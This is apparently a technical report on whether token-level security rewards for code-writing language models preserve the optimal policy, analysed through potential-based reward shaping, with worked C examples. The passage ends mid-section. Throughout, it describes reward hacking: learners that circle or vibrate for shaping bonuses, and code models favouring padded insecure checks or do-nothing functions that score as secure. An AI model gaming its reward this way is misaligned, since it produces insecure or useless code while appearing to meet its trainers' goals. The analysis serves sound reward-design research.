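# Do token-level security rewards preserve the optimal policy? Potential-based reward shaping as a test for training code models

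## What are token-level security rewards, and what does it mean to preserve an optimal policy?

A token-level security reward is a training signal for language models that write code. The model writes a program one token at a time, where a token is a word, a symbol or a fragment of either. Reinforcement learning makes programs with a high numerical reward more likely. Trainers usually give one reward per finished program. A token-level scheme adds rewards for individual tokens that a vulnerability detector, or a second language model acting as judge, identifies as part of a secure implementation. Trainers hope this teaches the model which parts of a program make it secure. But the added rewards could change which program gets the highest total, so that even a model that learned perfectly would write something other than what its trainers wanted.

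Security rewards are used because code that works is often insecure. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran programs from 32 models against both ordinary tests and attacks. Among the newest flagship models, the share of single attempts that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) used a larger set of tasks and counted only working programs. They found 8% insecure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and between 24% and 60% for models with openly available weights. The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ partly because the studies used different tasks. In the *SPLASH* data, the task explains 57% of the variation in whether working code is insecure, and the choice of model only 6%.

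Security researchers sort these flaws by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue in which the American non-profit MITRE gives each type of weakness a number, such as CWE-89 for SQL injection. The most important type for this report is the out-of-bounds read, which MITRE's *CWE-125* defines as reading data past the end, or before the beginning, of the intended buffer. The Heartbleed bug was an out-of-bounds read that could expose private cryptographic keys. On Santos de Moura and colleagues' tasks, working code from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never contained this flaw, but code from OpenAI's newest models sometimes did.

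### Writing a program as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes problems as Markov decision processes, in which a learner in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe the version for language models. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is deterministic because the new token is added to the end of the text. The program ends when the model emits a special stop token (or, in practice, reaches a maximum length), after which there is no further reward.

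*CPGD* (2025) contrasts the token-level process with one that treats the entire response as a single action, so the episode ends after one step. The two are interchangeable for many purposes, but the single-action version has no intermediate states, so it cannot assign separate rewards to individual tokens.

A *policy* is the model's rule for assigning a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. The probability that the model writes a particular program is the product of these probabilities over the program's tokens.

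The *return* is the sum of all the rewards that a finished program collects. If the successive tokens earn r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the *discount*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Han and Hu leave it out, which amounts to setting it to 1, and *Hista and Numca* (2026), another paper on training language models, sets it to 1 explicitly. A smaller value has consequences that are easy to overlook. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on the hundredth token is worth about 0.37 at the start of the program, and the same reward on the two-hundredth token about 0.14. Of two equally good programs, the shorter now has the higher return. The discount is therefore part of what the training asks for, and any claim about the best program has to state it.

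Training also needs a way to tell whether a particular token was a good choice. Take the average return over all the ways the current policy might finish the program from a given state; this is the value of the state, V(s). Now take the same average over only those continuations that begin with a particular token a; this is the action value, Q(s, a). The difference is the token's *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

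Suppose completions of a half-written function get an average reward of 0.6, and those that begin with a certain token get an average of 0.8. That token has an advantage of 0.2. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. In practice, training uses an estimate of the advantage, and the estimate is often poor.

An *optimal policy* is a policy whose expected return no other policy exceeds. In text generation, a policy's expected return on a fixed prompt is the average return of all possible programs, weighted by how likely the policy is to write each one. An average cannot exceed its largest member, and it equals that member only if all the weight is on programs that share the highest return. So a policy is optimal on a prompt exactly when it writes only programs with the highest return, and if several tie, it can write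 any mixture of them. The optimal policies under a reward therefore depend only on which finished programs have the highest return.

No real model reaches the optimal policy, but that policy is still worth knowing because the reward favours it, given enough training time and capacity.

### One payment at the end, or many along the way

An *outcome reward* is a single reward for the finished program, assigned to the last token, while every other token gets zero. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali, 2026) uses a typical one, a weighted sum of a score for whether the program works and a score for whether a security tool finds problems in it. The first score gives partial credit to programs that parse, run or print something without passing the tests, but the reward is still an outcome reward because it is based on the program as a whole.

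Outcome rewards don't identify which tokens mattered. In the simplest training algorithm, the update for each token is proportional to the reward of the whole program. Suppose a function has 300 tokens and five of them determine whether it is safe. The same reward scales all 300 updates, so the model can learn which five matter only by averaging over many programs that differ at those tokens. According to *BoostAPR* (2026), a paper on training models to repair bugs, this makes the variance of the update grow in proportion to the length of the text. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about security in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*. They argue that when a long program has few safety-critical tokens, those tokens contribute a negligible share of the learning signal.

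*SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) examined several public collections of vulnerable code, split into steps at the blank lines. Even within the vulnerable examples, only 7% to 27% of the steps were vulnerable, depending on the collection. This makes token-level rewards attractive. If someone can identify the few places that matter, rewarding the model directly at those places should teach it faster than giving one reward for the whole program.

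Quan and colleagues acknowledge, though, that vulnerabilities rarely come from a single token; more often the program lacks some piece of logic or checks a condition too weakly. Their training method, SRCode, accordingly gives bonuses token by token but spreads its penalties over the whole program. Rahman and colleagues make the same point more sharply, noting that when the flaw is a missing check, there is no token to flag. Because secure code contains defensive tokens to reward, while insecure code may contain nothing in particular to punish, a dense security signal will tend to reward defensive-looking code, which is not quite the same as penalizing code that is open to attack.

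### What does the pointing

Every token-level scheme depends on a *detector*, meaning anything that judges code for vulnerabilities. The oldest kind is the static analyser, which examines source code without running it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ones. Bandit turns a Python program into a syntax tree and runs security checks on it. Semgrep looks for code that matches hand-written patterns. CodeQL stores the code in a database and can follow untrusted data from one function to another. Each alert comes with a line and a rule, so it is easy to convert into a reward for particular tokens. But a rule flags its pattern even when the task requires it, and no pattern can describe a missing authorisation check.

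A second kind of detector is a classifier trained on examples. Yu and colleagues built SecCodePRM, a process reward model, which scores each step of an unfinished answer. They added an output layer to a seven-billion-parameter code model to estimate how likely the latest step is to be safe, and trained it partly on pairs of vulnerable functions and their patched versions. In the vulnerable version, they labeled the steps that the patch changed as vulnerable and the rest as secure. The score for a step is the estimated probability that it is safe minus the probability that it is vulnerable, a number between −1 and 1. Unlike most static analysis, this works on unfinished code. Trained detectors can also evaluate whole programs. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses one during training, alongside separate reward terms for properties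 such as length and format.

The third option is to use a large language model to choose the tokens. Quan and colleagues prompt a 480-billion-parameter model to read each program and list the tokens that correspond to secure implementations, such as safe library functions, correct header files and defensive checks. Only the tokens on that list receive credit.

None of these detectors runs the program. Running it on hostile input generally gives better evidence, and *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that Santos de Moura and colleagues used, does this. Each of its 119 tasks has one set of tests for whether the code works and another for whether an attack succeeds. But a failed attack test applies to the whole program and does not identify the tokens responsible, so token-level rewards need another source for that information.

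### Four programs for one task

A small example, adapted from a CWEval task that Quan and colleagues use as a case study, illustrates the effect of different rewards. The model must write a C function that takes an array, its length and a string. If the string represents a valid index, the function returns the element at that index. If the string is not a number, or the number is negative or too large, the function returns −1. The caller always supplies a real array and string.

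Program A is correct and safe:

```c
int read_at(const int *arr, int len, const char *text) {
    char *end;
    long i = strtol(text, &end, 10);
    if (end == text || *end != '\0' || i < 0 || i >= len)
        return -1;
    return arr[i];
}
```

The library function `strtol` converts the text to a number and sets `end` to the first character it could not use, so the first two conditions catch text that is not a number. The other two check the lower and upper bounds.

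Program B is the same except that it lacks `i < 0`. It gives the right answer for valid indexes, indexes that are too large, and text like "abc", which is about all that ordinary tests tend to cover. Given "-5", it reads and returns whatever is in memory five places before the array. The first example in MITRE's entry for CWE-125 is nearly the same bug. The function there compares the index with the length but never with zero, and the fix is also one extra condition.

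No part of B's text contains the flaw, and whether B has the flaw at all depends on a declaration several lines away. If `len` had been an unsigned `size_t`, C on an ordinary 64-bit Linux machine would have converted the negative index to a huge positive number before comparing the two, and the upper-bound check would have rejected it by accident.

Program C is B with many redundant defensive checks:

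```c
int read_at(const int *arr, int len, const char *text) {
    if (arr == NULL || text == NULL) return -1;
    char *end;
    long i = strtol(text, &end, 10);
    if (end == text) return -1;
    if (end == text || *end != '\0') return -1;
    if (i >= len) return -1;
    if (arr == NULL) return -1;
    if (i >= len) return -1;
    return arr[i];
}
```

It looks careful. On every input the task allows, it does exactly what B does, including on "-5".

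The body of Program D is just `return -1;`. It never reads the array, so it cannot read out of bounds. Peng and colleagues warn that a benchmark that checks only for vulnerabilities will count a do-nothing solution like this as secure. Sijwali's small pilot produced a similar result. Bandit reported no issues in any of the trained model's output, though only 60% of it was syntactically valid and only 5% passed at least one test.

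| Program | What it is | Ordinary tests | Given "-5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct and safe | Passes | Returns −1 |
| B | A without the lower bound | Passes | Reads memory before the array |
| C | B with redundant checks | Passes | Reads memory before the array |
| D | Always returns −1 | Fails | Returns −1 |

Suppose the trainers add a token-level security reward to a *base objective*, the reward whose optimum they want to keep. Without discounting, each program's return is then its base return plus the sum of its token-level security rewards. The added reward *preserves the optimal policy* if the programs with the highest return are the same as before. It can still reorder the other programs and make learning faster or slower. If it instead raises C's return above A's, training favors C, and better training makes the model write C more reliably. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell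 proved in 1999 which added rewards can never change the optimum in this way. For any other reward, we have to calculate which of A, B, C and D has the highest return.

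## What did Ng, Harada and Russell prove?

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that trainers can assign any number to each state and add the change in that number to the learner's reward at every step without altering which policies are optimal. Conversely, they proved that any added reward without this form leads even a perfect learner to a worse policy in some environment.

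Researchers call the practice of adding such rewards *reward shaping*. The name comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed teaching animals complex behaviour by guiding them through simpler pieces of it. The theorem resembles a result that Porteus published in 1975 under the name "transformation method", according to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

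A well-known case of shaping gone wrong appeared a year before the theorem. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The learner circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

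The learning algorithm was working properly. It had found a policy with a high return, and a better algorithm would have circled more efficiently. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a similar failure in robot football, where a player rewarded for touching the ball vibrates against it and never tries to score.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, illustrates the problem with a row of four positions and a goal at the end. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, the last move into the goal gives 100, and rewards are not discounted. The best plan is to go straight to the goal. If the trainers add 3 for every step to the right, a step right gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gains 1. Going straight to the goal is then no longer best, because the learner can make any number of round trips and still collect the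 100 afterwards.

Klassen fixes this by numbering the four positions 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adding the change in that number to the reward. A step right still earns 3 extra, but a step left now loses 3.

| Reward | Step right | Step left | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward only | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Plus 3 for each step right | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Plus the change in the position's number | +2 | −4 | −2 |

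A round trip costs exactly what it cost before anyone added anything.

### The theorem

Write s for a state, a for the action the learner takes there and s′ for the state that follows. The base reward is R(s, a, s′). The trainers add F(s, a, s′), so the learner receives R + F. A *potential* is a function Φ that assigns a real number to every state, and F is *potential-based* if there is some Φ for which

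F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

at every step, where γ is the discount used in the return.

*Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates both directions of the theorem. The *sufficiency* direction is that if F is potential-based, every policy optimal under R + F is also optimal under R. Klassen adds that every policy optimal under R is also optimal under R + F, so the two sets of optimal policies are identical. The *necessity* direction is that if F is not potential-based, there exist transitions and a base reward R for which no policy optimal under R + F is optimal under R.

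The optimal policy stays the same whether the potential Φ comes from an excellent vulnerability detector or consists of random numbers. A bad potential can still slow learning and waste exploration, as Parr notes.

### Adding up the payments

The shortest proof of sufficiency adds up everything the shaping pays over a run. For three steps, with the discount applied to the second and third payments, the sum is

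(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The first payment contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contains −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to Φ(s₂). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. However long the run, every potential between the first and the last drops out, and after N steps the added total is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) completes the argument for a learner that never stops. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks towards zero as N grows, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). The learner does not choose its starting state, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, and the optimal policies stay optimal.

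Jenner and colleagues compare this to potential energy in physics, which is where the name comes from. The potential energy a hiker gains depends only on the heights where the walk starts and ends, not on the route.

Without a discount, the shaping rewards around a closed loop that starts and ends at state s sum to Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0, whatever states the loop passes through. If Randløv and Alstrøm had based the reward on the change in distance to the goal, the bicycle would have lost as much reward riding away from the goal as it gained riding toward it on each circle.

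With discounting, the shaping rewards around a loop of n steps add up to (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive if Φ(s) is negative. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that steps in a loop can yield positive shaping rewards under discounting, but looping cannot raise the return. Going round the loop delays all later shaping rewards by n steps, which changes their total from −Φ(s) to −γⁿΦ(s) and cancels the reward from the loop.

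### The same result, one action at a time

Klassen presents a different proof, which uses action values. Let Q*(s, a) be the average return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*, which splits the return into the next reward and everything later:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over the states that might follow, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

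Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The subtracted Φ(s′) can go inside the maximum because it is the same for every a′. The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the added reward F, so Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. That equation has only one solution if rewards are discounted or every policy eventually finishes, so Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) is the optimal action value under R + F.

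Φ(s) does not depend on a, so shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a given state. This leaves the order of the actions unchanged, including which is best and which are tied.

The shift by −Φ(s) applies to any policy, optimal or not. In the previous section's example, completions of the half-written function earned 0.6 on average, and those beginning with a certain token earned 0.8. If the half-written function has a potential of 0.5, shaping turns these averages into 0.1 and 0.3, and the token's advantage is still 0.2. Because the shift is the same for every policy, a policy 0.05 short of the optimum stays exactly 0.05 short. No trained model reaches the optimum, so a guarantee that covers every policy is probably more useful in practice than one that covers only the optimal policy.

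### Why no other form is always safe

Suppose F is not potential-based, and leave out the discount for simplicity. If F depends only on the two states, there must be a state from which two routes to the same end earn different added totals. Otherwise we could define the potential of each state as minus the added total from there to the end, and F would turn out to be potential-based after all. (If F depends on the action as well, the argument is even simpler, because two actions leading to the same state can earn different amounts.)

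Suppose a direct route to the end earns no added reward, while a detour earns 4. The theorem allows any choice of environment, so we can set the base reward to 2 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. The direct route is then better under the base reward alone, but adding F makes the detour better, by 4 to 2. In general, if the added totals differ by Δ, a base reward of Δ/2 for the route with the smaller added total, and 0 for the other, is enough for F to reverse which route is better. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) use the same construction in *BAMDP Shaping*, in a proof modelled on the 1999 one.

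This proves only that a harmful environment exists. If the direct route had a base reward of 10, the detour's extra 4 would do no harm. An added reward that fails the test may therefore be harmless on a particular task, but that has to be checked. Ng and colleagues say in their abstract that other transformations may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process).

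The 1999 version assumes nothing about the transitions, so any action in any state might lead to any other state. Trainers usually know more than that. Someone training a robot to cross a maze may not know where the walls are, but does know that the robot will not jump from one corner to the opposite one. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping is still necessary when trainers can rule out some transitions in advance. The main requirement is that, wherever two different next states are possible, different actions could lead to them, so that the learner can choose between them in some permitted environment. Their result still ranges over every base reward and every environment consistent with what the trainers know. In text generation, the transitions are fully known, since each token extends the text.

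### Finished episodes must share one potential

So far, only the −Φ(s₀) term of the telescoped sum has mattered. The other term, γᴺΦ(s_N), does not decay to zero when a run stops after N steps. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that this term can change the optimal policy. It can do so because the learner's actions determine the final state, though not the starting state.

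His counterexample has two terminal states. Entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, so the learner should prefer the second. But the first has a potential of 1000 and the second a potential of 10, while the state before them has a potential of 0. Without discounting, the shaped reward is 1000 for entering the first and 110 for entering the second. The learner therefore prefers the first, and it does so for any discount factor above about 0.1.

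Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops. The final shaping reward is then minus the potential of the state just before the end, which cancels the shaping reward the learner has accumulated. Leaving out the final shaping reward, as Grześ had suggested in earlier work, does not help. The leftover term is then the potential of the state just before the end, so the same counterexample works one step earlier.

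Suppose an unfinished program has a potential of 0.1 for every `if` statement it contains, again with no discount. Program C from the previous section, which has six and still reads out of bounds, receives 0.6 in added reward while the model writes it. The correct Program A has one and receives 0.1. If finished programs have potential zero, the stop token subtracts 0.6 from C's added reward and 0.1 from A's, so both total zero. If the trainers leave out this subtraction, C ends with 0.5 more than A.

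Without a discount, the potential of a finished program doesn't have to be zero, as long as it is the same for every finished program. With a discount, it must be zero unless all programs have the same length, because the discount shrinks a shared final potential more in a longer program.

This condition is easy to miss in the original theorem. In Klassen's account of the undiscounted case, every run ends in the same absorbing state, which the learner can never leave, so all endings automatically have the same potential. Programs end in many different texts, so their final potentials can differ. Grześ also counts a time limit as an ending, so a program cut off at the maximum length needs the same final potential as one the model finished itself.

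### The two discounts must match

The γ in γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) must be the one the learner uses for its return, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, specify. Trainers of language models often leave returns undiscounted, while 0.99 is a common setting elsewhere in reinforcement learning, so it would be easy to combine the two by accident. With 0.99 in the shaping and no discount on the return, the added total over N tokens is

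Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) − 0.01 × (Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(s_N))

The last part does not telescope. It depends on every state along the way, and on how many of them there are.

Suppose Φ is −0.5 for every unfinished program and 0 for every finished one. This potential contains no information about security, because it is the same for all unfinished programs. Yet each token before the last earns 0.99 × (−0.5) + 0.5 = +0.005, so 500 extra tokens earn 2.5. If the base reward runs from 0 to 1, a program that scores 0 now beats one that scores 1 but is 500 tokens shorter. With a potential of +0.5, each of those tokens loses 0.005, so the mismatch penalises length instead. The mismatch would therefore reward padding if the potential were minus the number of suspected flaws, and reward brevity if it were the estimated probability that the program is secure.

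If the return is also discounted at 0.99, the problem disappears. The last token earns 0.5 for reaching the finished state, and each extra token delays that reward, which reduces its discounted value. The rewards for the extra tokens exactly offset this loss, so shaping adds 0.5 to the return at any length.

Parr remarks that practitioners sometimes leave the discount out of the shaping term, which is the opposite mismatch. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in rewards that language models wrote for grid-world puzzles and simulated robots. These rewards did not enforce the discount correction and could include unrelated terms, such as penalties for standing still, so Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the optimal policy is preserved. They also warn that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes.

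### Potentials that change during training

The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed Φ. A detector may not stay fixed, because trainers can retrain a classifier or replace the judging model halfway through. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee survives if the shaping uses each state's potential at the time the learner visited it:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the moment of arrival in s and t′ the moment of arrival in s′. The sum telescopes as before, because the number that enters with a plus sign on arrival is the same one that enters with a minus sign on departure.

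Suppose an unfinished program has a potential of 0.2 when the model reaches it, and an update to the detector raises this to 0.7 before the next token. If the trainers subtract the recorded 0.2, it cancels the 0.2 added earlier. If they look the potential up again and subtract 0.7, the program's total reward ends up 0.5 lower, and this loss depends on which text the model was writing when the update happened.

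The potential does not have to converge. Some researchers had believed that a learner could not converge until its potential did, so Devlin and Kudenko tested learners with random potentials that kept changing throughout training, and the guarantee held. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) had shown that a fixed potential has the same effect as giving the learner different initial action values, but Devlin and Kudenko found that this is no longer true once the potential changes. Grześ's condition still applies, so every finished program needs a potential of zero under each version of the detector.

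To preserve the cancellation, trainers who reuse stored programs can either keep the potentials recorded when the model wrote the program or rescore the entire program with the new detector. If they rescore only some of its states, the cancellation fails wherever one shaping reward uses a state's old potential and the next uses its new one.

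## What does the theorem say when each state is the whole text so far?

For text generation, the theorem requires only that all finished programs answering the same prompt receive the same total added reward. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given state, so the potential-based form rules out no rewards here, though it rules out many in tasks such as solving a maze or riding a bicycle.

### Each text has only one history

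In most problems, a learner can reach the same state by several routes, as when a robot arm arrives at one position through different movements. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, calls a process *history-injective* if only one history can lead to each state. The states then form a tree that branches wherever the learner has a choice, and the branches never rejoin.

Language models have this property automatically. Because the state is the whole text so far, two different token sequences are two different states. As Siboni points out, this covers models that write code, and also agents that call tools, provided that the context records each tool's output. (The states have to be sequences of tokens, not characters. A model might write `return` as one token or as two fragments, and these count as two states even though the program looks the same.)

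Now take any added reward that gives each token some amount based on the text so far. Call these amounts F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, and define the potential of an unfinished program as everything its tokens have earned:

Φ(s_t) = F₀ + F₁ + … + F_{t−1}

If the potential Φ(s_t) is the sum of the added rewards so far, then Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) = F_t, so any added reward is potential-based. With a discount, the potential is instead the discounted sum so far, divided by γᵗ. The construction fails in a maze because two routes to the same square may give different total added rewards, and the square would then need two potentials.

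For example, a reward of 0.1 each time the model writes `if` has the same effect as the previous section's potential without the final subtraction. Program C therefore again ends 0.5 ahead of the correct Program A.

Jenner and colleagues illustrate the general problem in an appendix with a learner that starts at zero on the number line and walks either up for ever or down for ever. At most one path joins any two states, so every reward is the change in some potential, including rewards that clearly favour one direction. They conclude that having a potential is not enough, and that in their setting, with a discount and episodes that never end, the potential must also be bounded. Programs end, so for text the extra condition is the one on terminal states.

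Some papers on language models define equivalent rewards without requiring the potential to be zero at the end of the text. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) define two token-level rewards as equivalent if they differ by Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) for some potential Φ, and they cite the 1999 theorem for the claim that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. Read literally, this definition would make all token-level rewards equivalent, including one that rewards secure code and one that rewards insecure code. The omission has little effect on their argument, because the potential they use is the optimal value function, which they set to zero at the end of the text.

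*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) also requires a terminal potential of zero, along with matching discounts, and allows potentials that depend on the whole history. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) calls the zero terminal potential the only requirement on the potential when episodes are finite. On a tree, it is the only requirement on the potential or anything else.

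### The constant-total test

G(x, y) is the total added reward for program y, written in response to prompt x. The test below is this report's own derivation, not a published theorem, though its parts are standard. It assumes, as Han and Hu do, that returns are undiscounted and that every program ends.

An added reward preserves the optimal policies for every possible base objective if and only if, for each prompt x, G(x, y) is the same for all programs y.

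If every program that answers prompt x receives the same total added reward c(x), every policy's expected return on that prompt rises by c(x). This constant can differ between prompts, but the model does not choose its prompts, so every policy gains the same amount over the whole training set. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and the optimal policies remain optimal.

The other direction needs its own proof because the earlier proofs relied on choosing the environment's transitions. In text generation those transitions are fixed, so we can choose only the base reward.

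That is enough. Suppose two programs y and z answer the same prompt, and y receives Δ more added reward than z. As with the direct route and the detour in the previous section, let the base objective give z a reward of Δ/2 and every other program zero. Only z is optimal under this objective, but with the added reward, y's total is Δ/2 higher than z's, which completes the proof.

Jenner and colleagues use a shorter argument in a related proof. If the base reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so every policy must also be optimal under the added reward alone. This is only possible if the expected total of the added reward is the same for every policy. The argument also covers agents whose tools return random results, although the added total may then vary from run to run.

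The test is equivalent to the terminal condition that every finished program has potential zero. If every program that answers a prompt collects c(x), subtracting c(x) from the accumulated-reward potential defined above makes the potential of every finished program zero. Conversely, if finished programs have potential zero, the rewards telescope to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. *Length Value Model* (2026) shows this second direction for shaping with a model that predicts the remaining length of a text.

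The test is easier to apply because it doesn't require finding a potential. It also covers rewards that trainers assign in hindsight. Quan and colleagues' judging model reads a whole program before it lists the tokens that deserve credit, so the reward for the tenth token may depend on the fiftieth. Such a reward is not a function of the text so far, so the tree argument doesn't apply to it directly. The test still works because both halves of the proof use only the total reward added to each finished program.

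Here are the totals for the four programs from the first section under some simple added rewards. Program A is correct and safe, B lacks the lower bound, C adds redundant checks to B, and D always returns −1.

| Added reward | A | B | C | D | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for each `if` | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | No |
| 0.2 once, for the first comparison with `len` | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | No |
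| 0.01 for each line | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.03 | No |
| 0.1 for each `if`, all subtracted at the stop token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The one-time bonus fails only because D doesn't earn it. Wang and colleagues make the general point that giving a milestone bonus only once prevents the learner from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which course of action is best. A flat reward per line or per token fails because programs differ in length.

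A scheme that gives only bonuses can pass only if every program receives the same total. Since a model can always write something that earns no bonus, such as an empty program, in practice the scheme can give no bonuses. To pass with rewards that vary from token to token, a scheme must also include penalties. The tokens before the last can receive any rewards, as long as the last token's reward brings the total to the same amount for every program.

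Yi and Song (2026), in *HarnessMDP*, reached a similar conclusion about AI agents. They trained a controller that decides when a language model should draft, check, revise or submit its work. They proved that a bonus for particular actions can change the optimal policy, for instance by favouring unnecessary checks, and that potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero cannot. They gave no intermediate rewards, so the controller learned to check only where checking was associated with better results. Rewarding defensive tokens in a program resembles rewarding the agent for checking, because both reward something that is usually a good sign instead of the goal itself.

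The test applies to the optimal policy, not to individual training updates. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives the example of a two-token answer whose tokens earn +1 and −1. The rewards sum to zero, but an algorithm that weights each token's update by that token's own reward still makes the first token more likely and the second less likely.

### When there is only one base objective

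The constant-total test asks for safety under every base objective, and trainers usually have only one. With R(x, y) as the base return of program y, a reward that fails the test may still do no harm. Let y\* be a program with the highest base return, and y a worse one. Adding the two totals to the two base returns shows that y\* stays ahead exactly when

G(x, y) − G(x, y\*) < R(x, y\*) − R(x, y)

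y\* still scores higher than y if the added reward y collects beyond what y\* collects is smaller than y\*'s lead under the base objective. If the highest and lowest added totals on a prompt differ by less than the gap between the best base return and the next best, no program with a lower base return can become optimal.

Suppose the base objective gives 1 to programs that pass both the ordinary tests and the attack tests, and 0 to the rest, so only A gets a reward. With 0.1 added for each `if`, A gets 1.1 and C gets 0.6, so A still scores higher. But a version of C with twelve `if` statements would get 1.2, more than A.

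That doesn't yet make the optimal program insecure, because the model can pad A as well. A copy of A with twelve `if` statements gets 2.2, so the plain version is no longer optimal. For most padded insecure programs, there is a secure one with just as much padding that also gets the base reward of 1. The exception is near the maximum length, where working code takes up space that could hold more padding. If leaving out the working code makes room for more than ten extra `if` statements, a useless program full of them gets a higher reward than any secure one.

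The size of the gap depends on how the trainers score programs. With a pass-or-fail reward, the gap is 1. If the base return is instead the fraction of 100 tests a program passes, the gap between a perfect program and one that fails a single test is 0.01, and a single `if` is enough to close it.

Even when the gap is large enough, the added reward can still break ties. If several programs share the highest base return, only those with the highest G among them remain optimal. The added reward makes no new policy optimal, but it can make some previously optimal policies suboptimal. If the base objective counts only ordinary tests, A, B and C all tie, and the bonus for `if` statements makes C the only optimal program.

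*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) contains an example of this, though the paper states a stronger conclusion. Its training method gives wrong answers 0. Correct answers get

0.8 + 0.2 × q

where q is a number between 0 and 1 that a second model assigns to the quality of the reasoning. The paper presents a theorem that this preserves the set of optimal policies for the plain reward, which is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

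Correct answers still score higher than incorrect ones, since they get at least 0.8. But suppose two correct answers have quality scores of 0.9 and 0.4. They tie under the plain reward, so any mixture of them is optimal. Under the new reward they get 0.98 and 0.88, so a model that ever writes the second is no longer optimal. The proof uses a potential and telescopes the sum correctly, but it shows that the added total equals the finished answer's quality score (apart from a discount factor). The terminal potential is therefore not zero and differs between answers. The potential also depends on whether the finished answer is correct, which the text so far does not determine.

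The method makes a weaker guarantee. If a correct answer exists, no policy that ever gives a wrong answer becomes optimal. That may be enough, because the aim was to favour better reasoning among correct answers. Breaking ties between correct answers is harmful only if the tie-breaker favours undesirable ones. The method also seems to have worked, since Llama-3.1-8B reached an average accuracy of 24.2% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 20.4% after training on the plain reward alone.

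The weaker guarantee also does not cover suboptimal policies. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time, with a quality score of 0.1 on its correct answers, has an average reward of 0.9 × 0.82 ≈ 0.74. A model that is right 85% of the time, with a score of 0.9, has an average reward of 0.85 × 0.98 ≈ 0.83, so the reward ranks the less accurate model higher. This could not happen if the total added reward were constant.

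### Training with a KL penalty

Trainers often add a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the programs that the trained model π writes, where π_ref is the reference model. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the standard objective, in which β sets the strength of the penalty:

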